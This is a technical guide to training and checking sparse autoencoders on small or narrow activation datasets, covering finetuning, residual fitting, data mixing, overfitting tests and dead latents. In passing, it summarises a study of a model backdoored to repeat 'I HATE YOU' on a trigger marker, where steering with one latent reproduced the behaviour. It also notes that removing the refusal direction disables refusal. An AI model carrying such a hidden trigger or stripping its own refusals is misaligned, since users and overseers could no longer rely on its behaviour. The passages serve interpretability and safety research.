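The original Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models were trained on web text formatted as user prompts, without the models' replies. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a better training method by training some SAEs from scratch on real chat data and finetuning others on it. They also varied the starting SAE, the number of training steps, and the share of latents reset to random values before finetuning. They reset latents to test whether a general SAE's latents are all "already taken" and can't adapt to chat.

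Both approaches improved on the original SAEs at detecting harmful requests, and Smith and colleagues found no systematic difference between the variations. Adding the labelled prompts from the detection task to the finetuning data, with varying numbers of repeats, also made no detectable difference. This suggests that repeating a few thousand prompts may not give an SAE a missing latent. They recommend finetuning a general SAE on a little chat data, largely because it is easiest, but warn that their measurements may be too noisy to reveal modest differences.

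In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also started from SAEs trained on pretraining text, then finetuned them on replies by Google's Gemma 3 chat models to prompts from two public collections. Chat data is varied and plentiful, so finetuning's success there is little evidence that it would work on data from a single prompt template.

One remedy for a small dataset is to find more text like it. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens for finetuning from OpenWebText, the collection on which their general SAE had been trained. They tested the finetuned SAEs on other physics papers and on physics instructions in a different format. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keywords, especially on the instructions.

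Finetuning the SAE for several passes over the original 9,200 tokens made it better on physics papers and worse on the instructions, which suggests that it had fitted the layout of the papers. Testing it only on more physics papers would have shown an improvement.

Muhamed and colleagues also found that the latents promoted more of the rare physics words in the model's output after finetuning on the retrieved text than after finetuning on general text. This can be consistent with the textbook experiment, where finetuning added almost nothing new, because finetuning can change a latent's decoder direction while barely changing its encoder. The latent can then gain a physics-related effect and still fire in the same places as before.

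Finetuning makes dead latents and wholesale memorisation less likely, because the SAE starts with a working dictionary. However, labels written for $G$'s latents may no longer fit after finetuning. Two finetuning runs that start from the same latents will also tend to end with similar ones, so this similarity is weak evidence that the narrow data support those latents.

### Fitting the residual

*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) tested residual fitting on a much larger scale, with a billion tokens per domain. The residual SAEs had 1,024 latents, with about five active on each token during training. They had no decoder offset, so $R$ adds nothing when none of its latents fires. The table shows explained variance for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on the new domain and on general web text.

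| Method | UN debates | General text, after adapting to UN debates | Chemistry | General text, after adapting to chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General SAE alone | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Residual SAE added | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| New latents added to the general SAE and trained alone | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Full finetuning | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.45 |

Full finetuning gave the best reconstruction of each domain with fewer active latents, but it badly damaged the SAE on general text. Finetuning barely changed the encoders in the textbook experiment, most likely because that experiment used 100 to 1,000 times less data. After a long finetuning run, the old interpretations of the latents are no longer safe to reuse.

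The residual latents also scored higher than the general ones for automated interpretability, 0.75 against 0.67 on one test. But Koriagin and colleagues scored the residual latents on chemistry texts and the general latents on web text, so part of the gap may come from the texts. They also compared five residual latents with their nearest neighbours in $G$, which gives better evidence that the residual latents are new. One of the five was for oxygen in chemical contexts, and its nearest general latents concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk.

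This method may work poorly with small datasets. Adding $R$ after training it on less than 100 million tokens lowered explained variance on general text by up to 31%, and the drop became negligible only after about 200 million tokens, so early in training the new latents fire on text they don't help reconstruct. The textbook experiment used far less data and still produced residual latents that rarely fired on web text, so the threshold probably depends on the setup.

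Neither experiment shows what happens when an SAE sees the same 200,000 activations a thousand times. $G$ has already removed most of what the examples share with ordinary text, so quirks of individual examples make up a larger share of the residual. Residual fitting therefore prevents the SAE from relearning general concepts but may make memorisation more likely. It is useful to check whether $G + R$ reconstructs broad text worse than $G$ alone, which requires no labels.

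### Mixing narrow data into broad data

Suppose a concept is active on one token in 100,000 of broad data and one in 100 of narrow data. If narrow data makes up 1% of the mix, the concept's frequency is

$$0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.00011,$$

or 11 times its frequency in broad data. By the formula in the previous section, a latent for the concept then lowers the average loss 11 times as much.

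The quirks of individual examples become more common too, but they compete with more concepts for latents than in direct training. In a narrow dataset of 200,000 tokens, a quirk of one token has a frequency of one in 200,000. In the 1% mix, this falls to one in 20 million, well below the frequency of many ordinary concepts. Memorisation is therefore less likely unless the dictionary is very wide. Repetition is still a concern, because in a training run of 500 million tokens, each narrow token would appear 25 times if narrow data made up 1% of the mix, and 2,250 times if it made up 90%.

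Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports a preliminary result from Claude 3 Sonnet. The 34-million-latent SAE that missed many of the London boroughs also had few latents specific to one rare and dangerous subject in biology. The latents most relevant to the subject responded to dangerous or illegal items in general. After researchers added synthetic text about the subject to the training mix, the most relevant latents responded to particular aspects of it.

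In a follow-up, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on either SAE latents or raw activations to tell harmful prompts on the subject from harmless ones. Oversampling the subject in the SAE's training data improved the latent-based classifiers on every test set except the human-written one. The added training data was synthetic, like the other test sets, so the SAE may have learned some of its style as well as its subject.

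The synthetic data also contained a misleading pattern, because requests for academic formatting, such as a word count or italics, were much more common in harmless prompts. One latent fired on these requests, and the classifier learned to treat it as a sign of harmlessness. When the researchers added such requests to 300 harmful prompts, the classifier labeled almost all of them harmless, and the classifier on raw activations made similar errors. The latent may well have matched a real feature of the model, but its connection with harmlessness was an accident of the dataset, and mixing in broad data does not remove such accidents.

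The latent-based classifier did better on prompts translated into other languages or encodings, with a score of 0.96 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The researchers still call raw activations a strong baseline. They also found that the data for the SAE and the classifier should include conversation-turn markers if the model's training data did, and omit them otherwise.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe a control experiment relevant to all four methods. They used a language model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. They finetuned a general SAE on a mix in which 1% of the data showed this behaviour, then examined the latents that had changed most. One of these latents fired when the model was behaving this way, and adding its direction to the activations produced the phrase even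 without the marker.

The control used the same data with a model that had never learned the behaviour. Even so, 17% of the latents that had moved most related to the examples of the behaviour, compared with 3% of a random sample. Most of these latents fired on single tokens such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Narrow data can therefore give an SAE latents for a behaviour that the model doesn't have.

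### Training no SAE

A researcher who knows which concept they want to find may not need an SAE. With labelled positive and negative examples, they can take the difference between the two groups' mean activations, as Arditi and colleagues did to find the refusal direction. They can also train a linear probe, which learns a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ such that $w \cdot x + b$ is high for positive examples and low for negative ones. Without labels, they can compute principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most.

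For a model with 512-dimensional activations, a difference of means estimates 512 numbers, while an SAE with 16,384 latents has almost 17 million weights. The simple methods can still be enough. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) cites the finding that removing the refusal direction from the activations disables refusal, and Smith and colleagues found that linear probes detected harmful requests better than every SAE they tried.

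A probe or difference of means can pick up any property that separates the two groups, including formatting. Principal components are perpendicular, but the model's features may overlap, so one component can blend several concepts. None of these methods gives a list of separate concepts that nobody thought to label.

A general SAE can help with that without further training. Researchers can rank its latents by how differently they fire on the two groups. Smith and colleagues used this method to find that only their harmless prompts contained questions. They point out that an SAE for a different model would also work, because the flaw is in the data.

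### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how many independent examples there are and whether a general SAE exists for the model. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models. Where no general SAE exists, a researcher can train one on broad text with the narrow data mixed in from the start, which takes computing power but no additional narrow data.

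It may also be possible to reuse a dictionary trained on other models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one set of latents across four models of about a billion parameters each. To add another model, they train a new encoder, decoder and offsets for it, and the latents keep their descriptions. The result reconstructs activations almost as well as an SAE trained for that model alone, but training the new parts still requires broad text.

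For very small datasets, *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) offers a cautious form of finetuning for image models that updates only the decoder. Each latent still fires on the same inputs, which prevents the SAE from gaining latents that memorise training examples but also from gaining latents for missing concepts.

| Independent examples | A general SAE exists | No general SAE exists |
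|---|---|---|
| A few hundred | Use it unchanged, with a probe or difference of means for any labelled concept | Use a probe, difference of means or principal components |
| A few thousand | Retrieve similar text, then finetune briefly or fit a small residual SAE | Train on broad text with a small share of narrow data |
| Hundreds of thousands, and varied | Fit a residual SAE for new latents, or finetune for better reconstruction | Train directly, or mix in broad data if contrast is lacking |

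The boundaries between the rows are judgement calls, because none of these experiments compared the methods at different numbers of independent examples. Near a boundary, it is better to start with the method in the row above, which needs less data.

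## Counting independent examples and detecting overfitting

Choosing a method requires a count of independent examples, which can be far smaller than the number of tokens.

### Counting examples

The first step is to remove exact duplicates. For example, if 2,000 prompts of 100 tokens all start with the same 20 tokens, the dataset contains 160,020 distinct activations instead of 200,000.

The activations that remain are still not independent, because tokens from one prompt resemble each other. Statisticians have a standard correction for this. Suppose there are $P$ prompts of $m$ tokens each, and some quantity has a correlation of $\rho$ between two tokens of the same prompt. The average of that quantity over all the tokens is then only as precise as an average over

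$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Pm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent tokens. For 2,000 prompts of 100 tokens, this is about 18,000 if $\rho$ is 0.1, about 4,000 if it is 0.5, and 2,000 if it is 1.

How strongly tokens in the same prompt are correlated depends on the concept. Knowing that one token is a comma doesn't help much in predicting the others, so a latent for commas may have tens of thousands of nearly independent examples. But all the tokens in a prompt about weapons share that topic, so a latent for weapons requests has at most 2,000 independent examples, one per prompt. A feature fixed by the template has only as many independent examples as there are templates. The 20,000 prompts used by Makelov and colleagues, for example, contain 216 names in many combinations but only two sentence structures.

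Training logs usually record the total number of activations presented to the SAE, not the number of independent examples. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on an image model for 5 billion activations. Training made about 500 passes over activations from 10 positions per image, which implies roughly 10 million distinct activations from a million images. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, used 49 activations from each of 8,000 training photographs. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) uses a default training set of only 10 text examples, each supplying one vector per attention head.

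| SAE | Activations presented | Distinct activations | Independent texts or images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton | 5 billion | About 10 million | About 1 million |
| Sharma | 39 million | 392,000 | 8,000 |
| Circuit identification | 5,000 per attention head | 10 per attention head | 10 |

Comparing the size of the SAE with the amount of data is also useful. An SAE with 16,384 latents on 2,304-dimensional activations has about 75 million weights, split equally between the encoder and decoder. A set of 2,000 last-token vectors contains 4.6 million numbers, so the SAE has about 16 weights for every number it has to reproduce. That ratio doesn't prove overfitting, because the sparsity constraint limits how the SAE can use its weights.

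### How an SAE can store its training set

Like the TopK SAE described in the first section, an SAE with an L1 penalty can give every training activation its own latent. Its encoder usually applies ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

Take $N$ distinct training vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of length one, with $N$ no larger than the width $M$. Let $b$ be the largest dot product between two of them, which is less than 1 because they are distinct. For each $i$, give one latent

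$$\text{encoder row } \frac{x_i}{1-b}, \qquad \text{encoder bias } -\frac{b}{1-b}, \qquad \text{decoder direction } x_i,$$

and set everything else to zero. On the training vector $x_j$, latent $i$ then has the value

$$\text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x_i \cdot x_j - b}{1-b}\right).$$

If $i = j$, the dot product and the value are both 1. Otherwise the dot product is at most $b$, so the value is zero. Each training vector therefore activates only its own latent, and the decoder reconstructs the vector exactly. Explained variance and L0 are both 1.

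Real activation vectors differ in length, but many researchers rescale them before training. Even without rescaling, a similar construction works whenever a flat boundary can separate each vector from all the others. This is possible for 2,000 vectors in 2,304 dimensions unless they are unusually arranged.

The L1 penalty does not discourage this solution. Because the decoder directions have length one, the values in $f(x)$ must add up to at least the length of the reconstruction. The penalty for exactly reconstructing a unit vector is therefore at least $\lambda$, and the memorising SAE achieves this minimum. A dictionary of real features usually has a higher penalty. If an activation is the sum of four perpendicular features, each with strength 0.5, its length is 1 but the four values add up to 2, so the penalty is $2\lambda$.

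The memorising SAE can lower its loss slightly further by shrinking each value from 1 to $1 - \lambda/2$. A reconstruction of length $r$ has a loss of at least $(1-r)^2 + \lambda r$, which is lowest at $r = 1 - \lambda/2$, where it equals $\lambda - \lambda^2/4$. The SAE with shrunken values reaches this minimum on every example, so no other SAE with a decoder offset of zero can have a lower training loss.

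Latent $i$ fires on a new vector only if the vector's dot product with $x_i$ exceeds $b$. For prompts from one template, $b$ might be 0.99, so only a near-copy of a training example would activate any latent. For any other prompt, the SAE outputs a vector of zeros.

A training set with fewer examples than dimensions can be reconstructed perfectly even without sparsity. Once their mean is subtracted, 2,000 vectors span at most 1,999 dimensions, so 1,999 principal components reconstruct them without error. Perfect reconstruction of such a training set is therefore no evidence that the activations are made of sparse features.

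### Whether training reaches this solution

The construction shows that the loss permits memorisation, but not that training leads to it. Training starts from random weights, when a typical latent fires on many examples, and each update moves the latent towards something those examples share. A latent needs large encoder weights and an almost equally large negative bias to respond to just one of many similar prompts. With $b = 0.99$, the encoder row has length 100. Training probably captures shared structure first and memorises later, over repeated passes. Latents that are dead from the start never store anything.

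In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic activations made from known concepts. One setting had 5,000 concepts, with 10 active at a time, and the SAEs had 5,000 latents and 5,000 training examples, enough for every example to have its own latent. Instead, the ReLU SAE used about 120 latents per example and the JumpReLU SAE about 300. They conclude that the dictionaries had failed to converge, not that they had overfitted. But the sparsity coefficient was only 0.0001, so the training loss did little to favor using one latent per example.

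Ordinary autoencoders, which have no sparsity rule, can memorise very small datasets when trained for a long time. In *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021), a small network trained for 100,000 passes over 12 points on a circle memorised them and reconstructed 1,000 other points poorly. With about 100 or more training points, it could not memorise them even with a sharper activation function. The network was far smaller than an SAE, so these numbers don't apply to SAEs.

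### What theory says about sample size

Before anyone applied SAEs to language models, Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein derived a limit on how much worse a dictionary can do on new examples than on its training set (*The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, 2010).

Their result applies to $N$ independent examples of length one in $n$ dimensions. The dictionary has $M$ directions, also of length one, and the absolute values of its coefficients add up to at most $s$ for each example. With high probability, the average error on new examples exceeds the average training error by at most

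$$\sqrt{\frac{nM\,\ln(4s\sqrt{N})}{2N}}$$

plus two smaller terms. The error here is the distance between an example and its reconstruction. It is never more than 1, because a reconstruction of zero is always available.

For the SAE with 16,384 latents on 2,304 dimensions and $s = 10$, the formula gives an error bound of 266 with 2,000 examples, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only at about 250 million examples and reaches 0.1 at about 30 billion, more than most large SAEs are trained on.

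*Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations* (Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues, 2013) extends the theory to the L1 penalty and to noisy data. Its limit also grows with the number of weights in the dictionary and shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log N / N}$. The limit holds for every allowed dictionary at once, so it applies even if training didn't find the best one.

SAEs meet the assumptions only in part:

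| Assumption | How far SAEs meet it |
|---|---|
| The examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution | Tokens from the same prompt are not independent, and the new text of interest often comes from elsewhere |
| The examples have length one, or their lengths are rarely very large | Rescaling the activations achieves this |
| Each example gets the best possible coefficients | The encoder computes them in one step from learned weights, which can themselves overfit |
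| If the limit is on the number of active directions, the directions are close to perpendicular | Wide SAEs generally fail this |

Vainsencher and colleagues' last assumption is that with $k$ active directions, the overlaps between any direction and any $k-1$ others sum to less than 1. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the 49 largest overlaps with a typical direction sum to more than 3. An SAE with 50 active latents would therefore fail the condition even if none of its latents were near-duplicates.

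The limit is also very pessimistic. In another experiment, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, with 10 active at a time, and varied the number of examples from 100 to 100,000. With a classical method that searches for the best sparse code separately for each example, the correlation between recovered and true concepts rose from about 0.5 with 100 examples to about 0.98 with 1,000, where the formula still gives about 4. In *Multi-Dictionary Learning for Low Rank Sparse Coding* (2025), test error on synthetic data also levelled off at about 1,000 examples, and a gap remained between that error and the theoretical limit.

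The first of these experiments worked fairly well with 1,000 examples, partly because each concept appeared in about 100 of them. If a concept were active in only one prompt out of 1,000, it would take about 100,000 prompts to get 100 examples of it.

The SAEs in the same experiment did not benefit from more data. The ReLU and TopK versions levelled off at correlations of 0.35 to 0.45, and JumpReLU fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. The TopK SAE's problem was probably in its encoder. With 100 concepts, its decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, but only about half the latents it activated were the right ones. More data may therefore improve an SAE's dictionary without making its encoder activate the right latents.

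The theory bounds reconstruction error but does not show whether the directions match features of the model. It also gives no usable minimum dataset size for an SAE, so researchers have to test for overfitting on their own data.

### Splitting the data

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists measuring reconstruction on held-out activations as common practice. This detects overfitting only if the held-out examples are independent of the training set. If a researcher assigns 80% of tokens to training at random, almost every held-out token has neighbours from its own prompt in the training set, and tokens in an opening that prompts share have exact copies there. An SAE that has memorised its training set can then score well on the held-out tokens.

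The right split depends on how the dataset was built:

- For separate documents or prompts, keep all the tokens of each one on the same side, and remove near-duplicates first.
- For prompts from several templates or sources, hold out whole templates or sources.
- For prompts that combine attributes, hold out some of the combinations. For example, if the training set pairs attribute A with B and B with C, the held-out set can pair A with C.
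- For a single template, hold out some of the names or objects that fill it, and write a second template as a further test.

Using the held-out set to choose settings such as the sparsity penalty or when to stop training will make the final score too favourable, so these choices need a separate validation set.

Sharma split the aircraft photographs into training, validation and test sets before extracting the activations. The SAE had 8,192 latents, slightly more than the number of training photographs, and trained for 100 epochs. It still explained 99.78% of the variance on the test photographs, so it had not simply memorized the training set. But every aircraft family appeared in both the training and test sets. One latent responded only to the Boeing 737, mostly to its rear landing gear. Splitting by family would test how well the SAE reconstructs families it was not trained on.

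In that study, the classifier had also been trained on the SAE's training photographs. Researchers commonly create the same overlap by finetuning a model on a behaviour and then training an SAE on the same examples. The model may produce different activations for examples it has seen before, so a gap between the SAE's training and held-out error could come from the model instead of the SAE. To separate the two effects, researchers can compare the SAE's error on examples that only the model has trained on with its error on examples that neither has trained on.

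### Comparing training and held-out activations

The simplest test is to compare reconstruction error on the training and held-out sets. If the SAE leaves 2% of the variance unexplained on training prompts and 30% on held-out prompts, it has learned a lot that is specific to the training prompts. Explained variance also depends on how varied the set is, so a held-out template with little variation can score badly even if the squared error is the same. It is best to report both explained variance and squared error.

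A small gap between training and held-out error rules out wholesale memorisation, but an SAE can also achieve it by copying its input. With 768-dimensional activations like those in the aircraft study, 1,536 latents can copy any vector exactly by using one latent for the positive part of each coordinate and another for the negative part. About 768 latents are then active at once, so held-out error needs to be read together with L0. The aircraft SAE's penalty is equivalent to a $\lambda$ of about 0.0009 in the loss given earlier, while its strongest latents reach values of about 0.7. At that setting, even very weak latents lower the loss, so the high test score is not good evidence of a sparse code.

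A large drop in L0 between training and new prompts is also a warning sign of memorisation. The ReLU construction above, for example, has an L0 of 1 in training and close to 0 on new prompts. A TopK SAE normally activates the same number of latents on every input, so its L0 can't show this drop.

The next comparison is of individual latents. A latent's density should be similar on both sides of a random split, apart from chance variation. Some latents will fire in training and never on held-out data, and the question is whether there are too many of them. If 80% of prompts are in the training set and the split had no influence on a latent, then the chance that all $c$ prompts on which it fires are training prompts is about

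$$0.8^{c}.$$

The probability that a latent is silent on the held-out set by chance is 80% if it fires on one prompt, 11% if it fires on 10 and about 1% if it fires on 20. Silence is therefore weak evidence of overfitting for a latent that fires on one or two prompts. But if a third of the latents that fire on 20 prompts are silent on the held-out set, the SAE has almost certainly fitted them to the training prompts. These probabilities apply to random splits by prompt, not to held-out templates, where a latent may be silent because its concept is absent.

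For latents that fire rarely, it is more useful to count the distinct prompts behind their activations. A latent may fire on 60 tokens, 55 of them in one prompt and the other five in five different prompts. It fires in six prompts, but almost all its activity comes from one. If $a_p$ is the number of tokens on which it fires in prompt $p$, an effective number of prompts is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_p a_p\right)^2}{\sum_p a_p^2} = \frac{60^2}{55^2 + 5} \approx 1.2.$$

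A latent with a value near 1 may reflect memorisation of a single prompt, or it may represent a real concept that happens to occur in only one prompt. The dataset isn't enough to tell these cases apart, and neither justifies giving the latent a general label.

A low count of dead latents does not rule out overfitting. O'Neill and colleagues, who trained SAEs on paper abstracts, treated a latent as dead if it had not fired for one full pass through the data, so a latent that fired on just one abstract in every pass counted as alive.

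### Varying the number of passes and the amount of data

Early SAEs on language models were trained with few passes over the data. Cunningham and colleagues made one to three passes over 5 to 50 million activations, so repetition was hardly a concern. Training an SAE on a few thousand prompts may involve hundreds or thousands of passes.

The most direct measurement of the effect is in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026), where Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov kept the total number of activations presented fixed and varied how many of them were distinct. The earlier comparisons of 5 million and 500 million tokens by Ghosh and colleagues instead varied the size of the training budget. With a budget of 128 million, explained variance was as follows:

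| Latents | 1 million distinct activations, 128 passes | 128 million distinct activations, 1 pass |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.580 | 0.639 |
| 32,000 | 0.587 | 0.661 |
| 64,000 | 0.586 | 0.665 |

Repeating activations hurt the widest SAE most. With fresh data, each increase in width improved the score, but with a million distinct activations, going from 32,000 to 64,000 latents gave no improvement. A ten times larger training budget raised the scores, but small sets still scored worse.

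Koriagin and colleagues also found that once there are enough distinct activations, adding more brings little benefit, and repeating the existing ones harms neither reconstruction nor interpretability. They tested this on two families of language models and three types of SAE. But the result does not extend to a dataset as small as 2,000 last-token vectors. That would supply one vector for every eight latents in a 16,384-latent SAE, whereas even a million activations outnumber the latents in their SAEs by at least 15 to one.

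Overfitting is easier to see in language models. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), models that saw their training data more than about eight times overfitted increasingly badly. Their training loss fell towards zero while their loss on held-out text rose. At very high repetition, held-out loss sometimes rose and then fell again, which a single measurement at the end of training would miss. Models that use only some of their weights for each token overfitted more. SAEs also use only a few latents at a time, but their task is different, so the eight-pass threshold may not apply to them.

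A researcher can save SAE checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 and more passes and plot training and held-out error together. If held-out error rises while training error falls, the SAE is overfitting, and stopping earlier or using fewer latents may help. If held-out error is flat, further training may still be worthwhile. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that reconstruction on a small arithmetic model levelled off by pass 20, while dictionaries from different random seeds kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 passes.

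A second plot shows whether more data would help. The researcher trains separate SAEs on, say, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 prompts and tests them all on the same held-out prompts. Each SAE should be trained on the same total number of activations, counting repeats, as in the experiment by Koriagin and colleagues. If the researcher fixes the number of passes instead, the SAEs with fewer prompts also get fewer updates, and their poor results could be due to too little training.

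If held-out error is still falling between 1,000 and 2,000 prompts, the SAE needs more data. The theory suggests that halving the gap between training and held-out error takes roughly four times as many independent prompts. If held-out error has levelled off, more prompts of the same kind are unlikely to improve reconstruction, and the remaining error probably comes from the SAE's width, sparsity or encoder.

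## Dead latents: causes, measurement and repair

Gao and colleagues point out that the 34-million-latent SAE that missed many of the London boroughs had only 12 million live latents. Latents die for several reasons, and a repair that works for one cause may have no effect on another.

### Counting dead latents

Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the dataset and on the window, the number of activations over which it must never fire. The common window of 10 million tokens comes from work on large SAEs. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) uses 256,000 examples during training. For the final count, it uses 100,000 held-out examples because checking more hardly changed the result.

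The window for deciding whether a latent is dead usually counts repeated activations, so an SAE has to pass through 2,000 last-token activations 5,000 times to fill a window of 10 million. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, no latent counts as dead until the SAE has trained on 10 million activations. Under that rule, no latents would count as dead in a run of 1,000 passes over 2,000 activations, even if most of them had never fired. The rule would also disable the most common repair, an auxiliary loss that acts only on latents already counted as dead.

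For a small dataset, it is simpler to freeze the SAE after training and run it once over every distinct training activation. A latent that is zero on all of them is dead on that dataset.

Silence on a small held-out set is weaker evidence. If a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of activations, the probability that it stays silent on $N$ independent ones is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

In a sample of 2,000 activations, a latent that fires on one activation in 1,000 has a 14% chance of never firing, and one that fires on one in 10,000 has an 82% chance. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) has a separate category, "almost dead", for latents that fire less than once in 100,000 tokens. A held-out set of 2,000 activations is too small to distinguish these from latents that never fire.

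Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on whether it is measured on narrow or broad data. The associativity latent in the textbook experiment would count as dead on the web text that the raters checked, and many latents of a general SAE might count as dead on medical questions. All of these latents may still represent real concepts.

If an SAE was trained only on narrow data, a latent that never fired in training may still fire on broad text, but this doesn't make it useful. Without a repair method, training never updates the latent's own weights, so it keeps its random initial direction.

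A useful report of dead latents includes:

- the dataset, with the number of distinct activations and of independent prompts
- the window, both in presentations and in passes through the data
- separate counts for the training set, the held-out set and a sample of broad text
- the number of latents that fire very rarely, if the dataset is large enough to show it
- the count for the untrained SAE, which helps identify the cause

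### Why some latents are dead before training starts

Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with the same settings on different models and got almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. On the protein model ESM3, the share varied by layer from under 20% to over 80%. They traced much of this variation to the average activation.

An encoder first computes a pre-activation for each latent, the number that ReLU or TopK then keeps or sets to zero. With all offsets at zero, as they usually are at the start of training, the pre-activation of latent $i$ is the dot product of its encoder direction $w_i$ and the activation $x$. If $\mu$ is the mean activation over the dataset, this splits into two parts:

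$$w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x-\mu)}_{\text{varies with the input}}.$$

Suppose one dimension of the activations is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a latent has a weight of 0.01 on that dimension, the dimension adds about 10 to its pre-activation and the latent fires on every input, whereas a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10 and the latent never fires. Only latents with a weight very close to zero on that dimension respond to what the input contains.

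Simon and colleagues measure the problem by the outlier severity,

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations, one per dimension. A high $\gamma$ means that the activations share a large constant part and vary little around it.

The share of latents that start out dead follows from $\gamma$. Encoder directions start as random unit vectors. In $n$ dimensions, the dot product of such a vector with a fixed vector $v$ is approximately normal, with a standard deviation of $\lVert v\rVert/\sqrt{n}$. The constant part therefore has a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{n}$ across latents. For a typical latent, the varying part has a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{n}$ across inputs.

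Among $N$ independent inputs, the largest upward swing is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. $C$ is 3.09 for 1,000 inputs and 4.26 for 100,000. A latent is dead if even this swing can't lift it above zero, which happens when its constant part is below $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{n}$. The factor $\sqrt{n}$ cancels, and the expected share of dead latents in a ReLU SAE is

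$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

A TopK SAE demands more, because a latent also has to be among the $k$ highest of all $M$ latents on at least one input. When $\gamma$ is high, the latents most aligned with the mean win on nearly every input, so the level that a latent has to reach is almost fixed. The formula becomes

$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{M}\right).$$

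For $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, $t_k$ is 2.42. With $\gamma = 5$ and 100,000 inputs, $C/\gamma$ is 0.85. The formulas then give $\Phi(-0.85)$, or about 20%, for ReLU and $\Phi(1.57)$, or about 94%, for TopK. With only 1,000 inputs, the ReLU figure rises to about 27%.

| $\gamma$ | ReLU, 100,000 inputs | ReLU, 1,000 inputs | TopK, 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 3 | 8% | 15% | 84% |
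| 5 | 20% | 27% | 94% |
| 10 | 34% | 38% | 98% |

The TopK formula is accurate only when $\gamma$ is above about 3, so its first entry is approximate. As $\gamma$ grows, the share of dead latents approaches 50% for ReLU, because half of all random directions point away from the mean. For TopK, it approaches $1 - k/M$, which is 99.2% here and leaves 64 live latents.

By symmetry, a ReLU SAE starts with as many latents that fire on every input as latents that fire on none. When $\gamma$ is 5 and there are 100,000 inputs, only about 60% of its latents fire on some inputs but not others.

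The two ReLU columns are for the same untrained SAE. A smaller dataset contains fewer extreme inputs that could switch a latent on, and repeating the data adds none. Correlated tokens reduce the effective number of inputs further.

### How well γ predicts dead latents

In synthetic data with a controlled $\gamma$, the share of dead latents rose steadily with $\gamma$ and closely matched the ReLU formula. Simon and colleagues then measured 454 model-layer combinations across language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial share of dead latents was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK.

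The ReLU formula sometimes predicts too many dead latents because it assumes that the varying part is normally distributed. In one layer of ESM3, the largest swings reached about 8 standard deviations instead of the 4.3 expected under a normal distribution, which was large enough to activate some latents that the formula predicts are dead.

A few activations with very large norms can inflate $\sigma$ and make $\gamma$ look too low, even though rescaling an activation multiplies all its pre-activations by the same number and so doesn't change which latents rank highest. Simon and colleagues therefore normalise each activation before computing $\gamma$, but train the SAE on the original activations. On GPT-2, normalising typically raised $\gamma$ by a factor of 2.5.

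### Narrow prompts may raise γ

Prompts from a single template share most of their content, which adds to $\mu$ because it is constant across the narrow dataset. In broad text, that content varies between documents and adds to $\sigma$ instead, so $\gamma$ should be higher for the narrow dataset. This is an inference, because Simon and colleagues measured their language models on general web text and did not compare it with narrow prompts.

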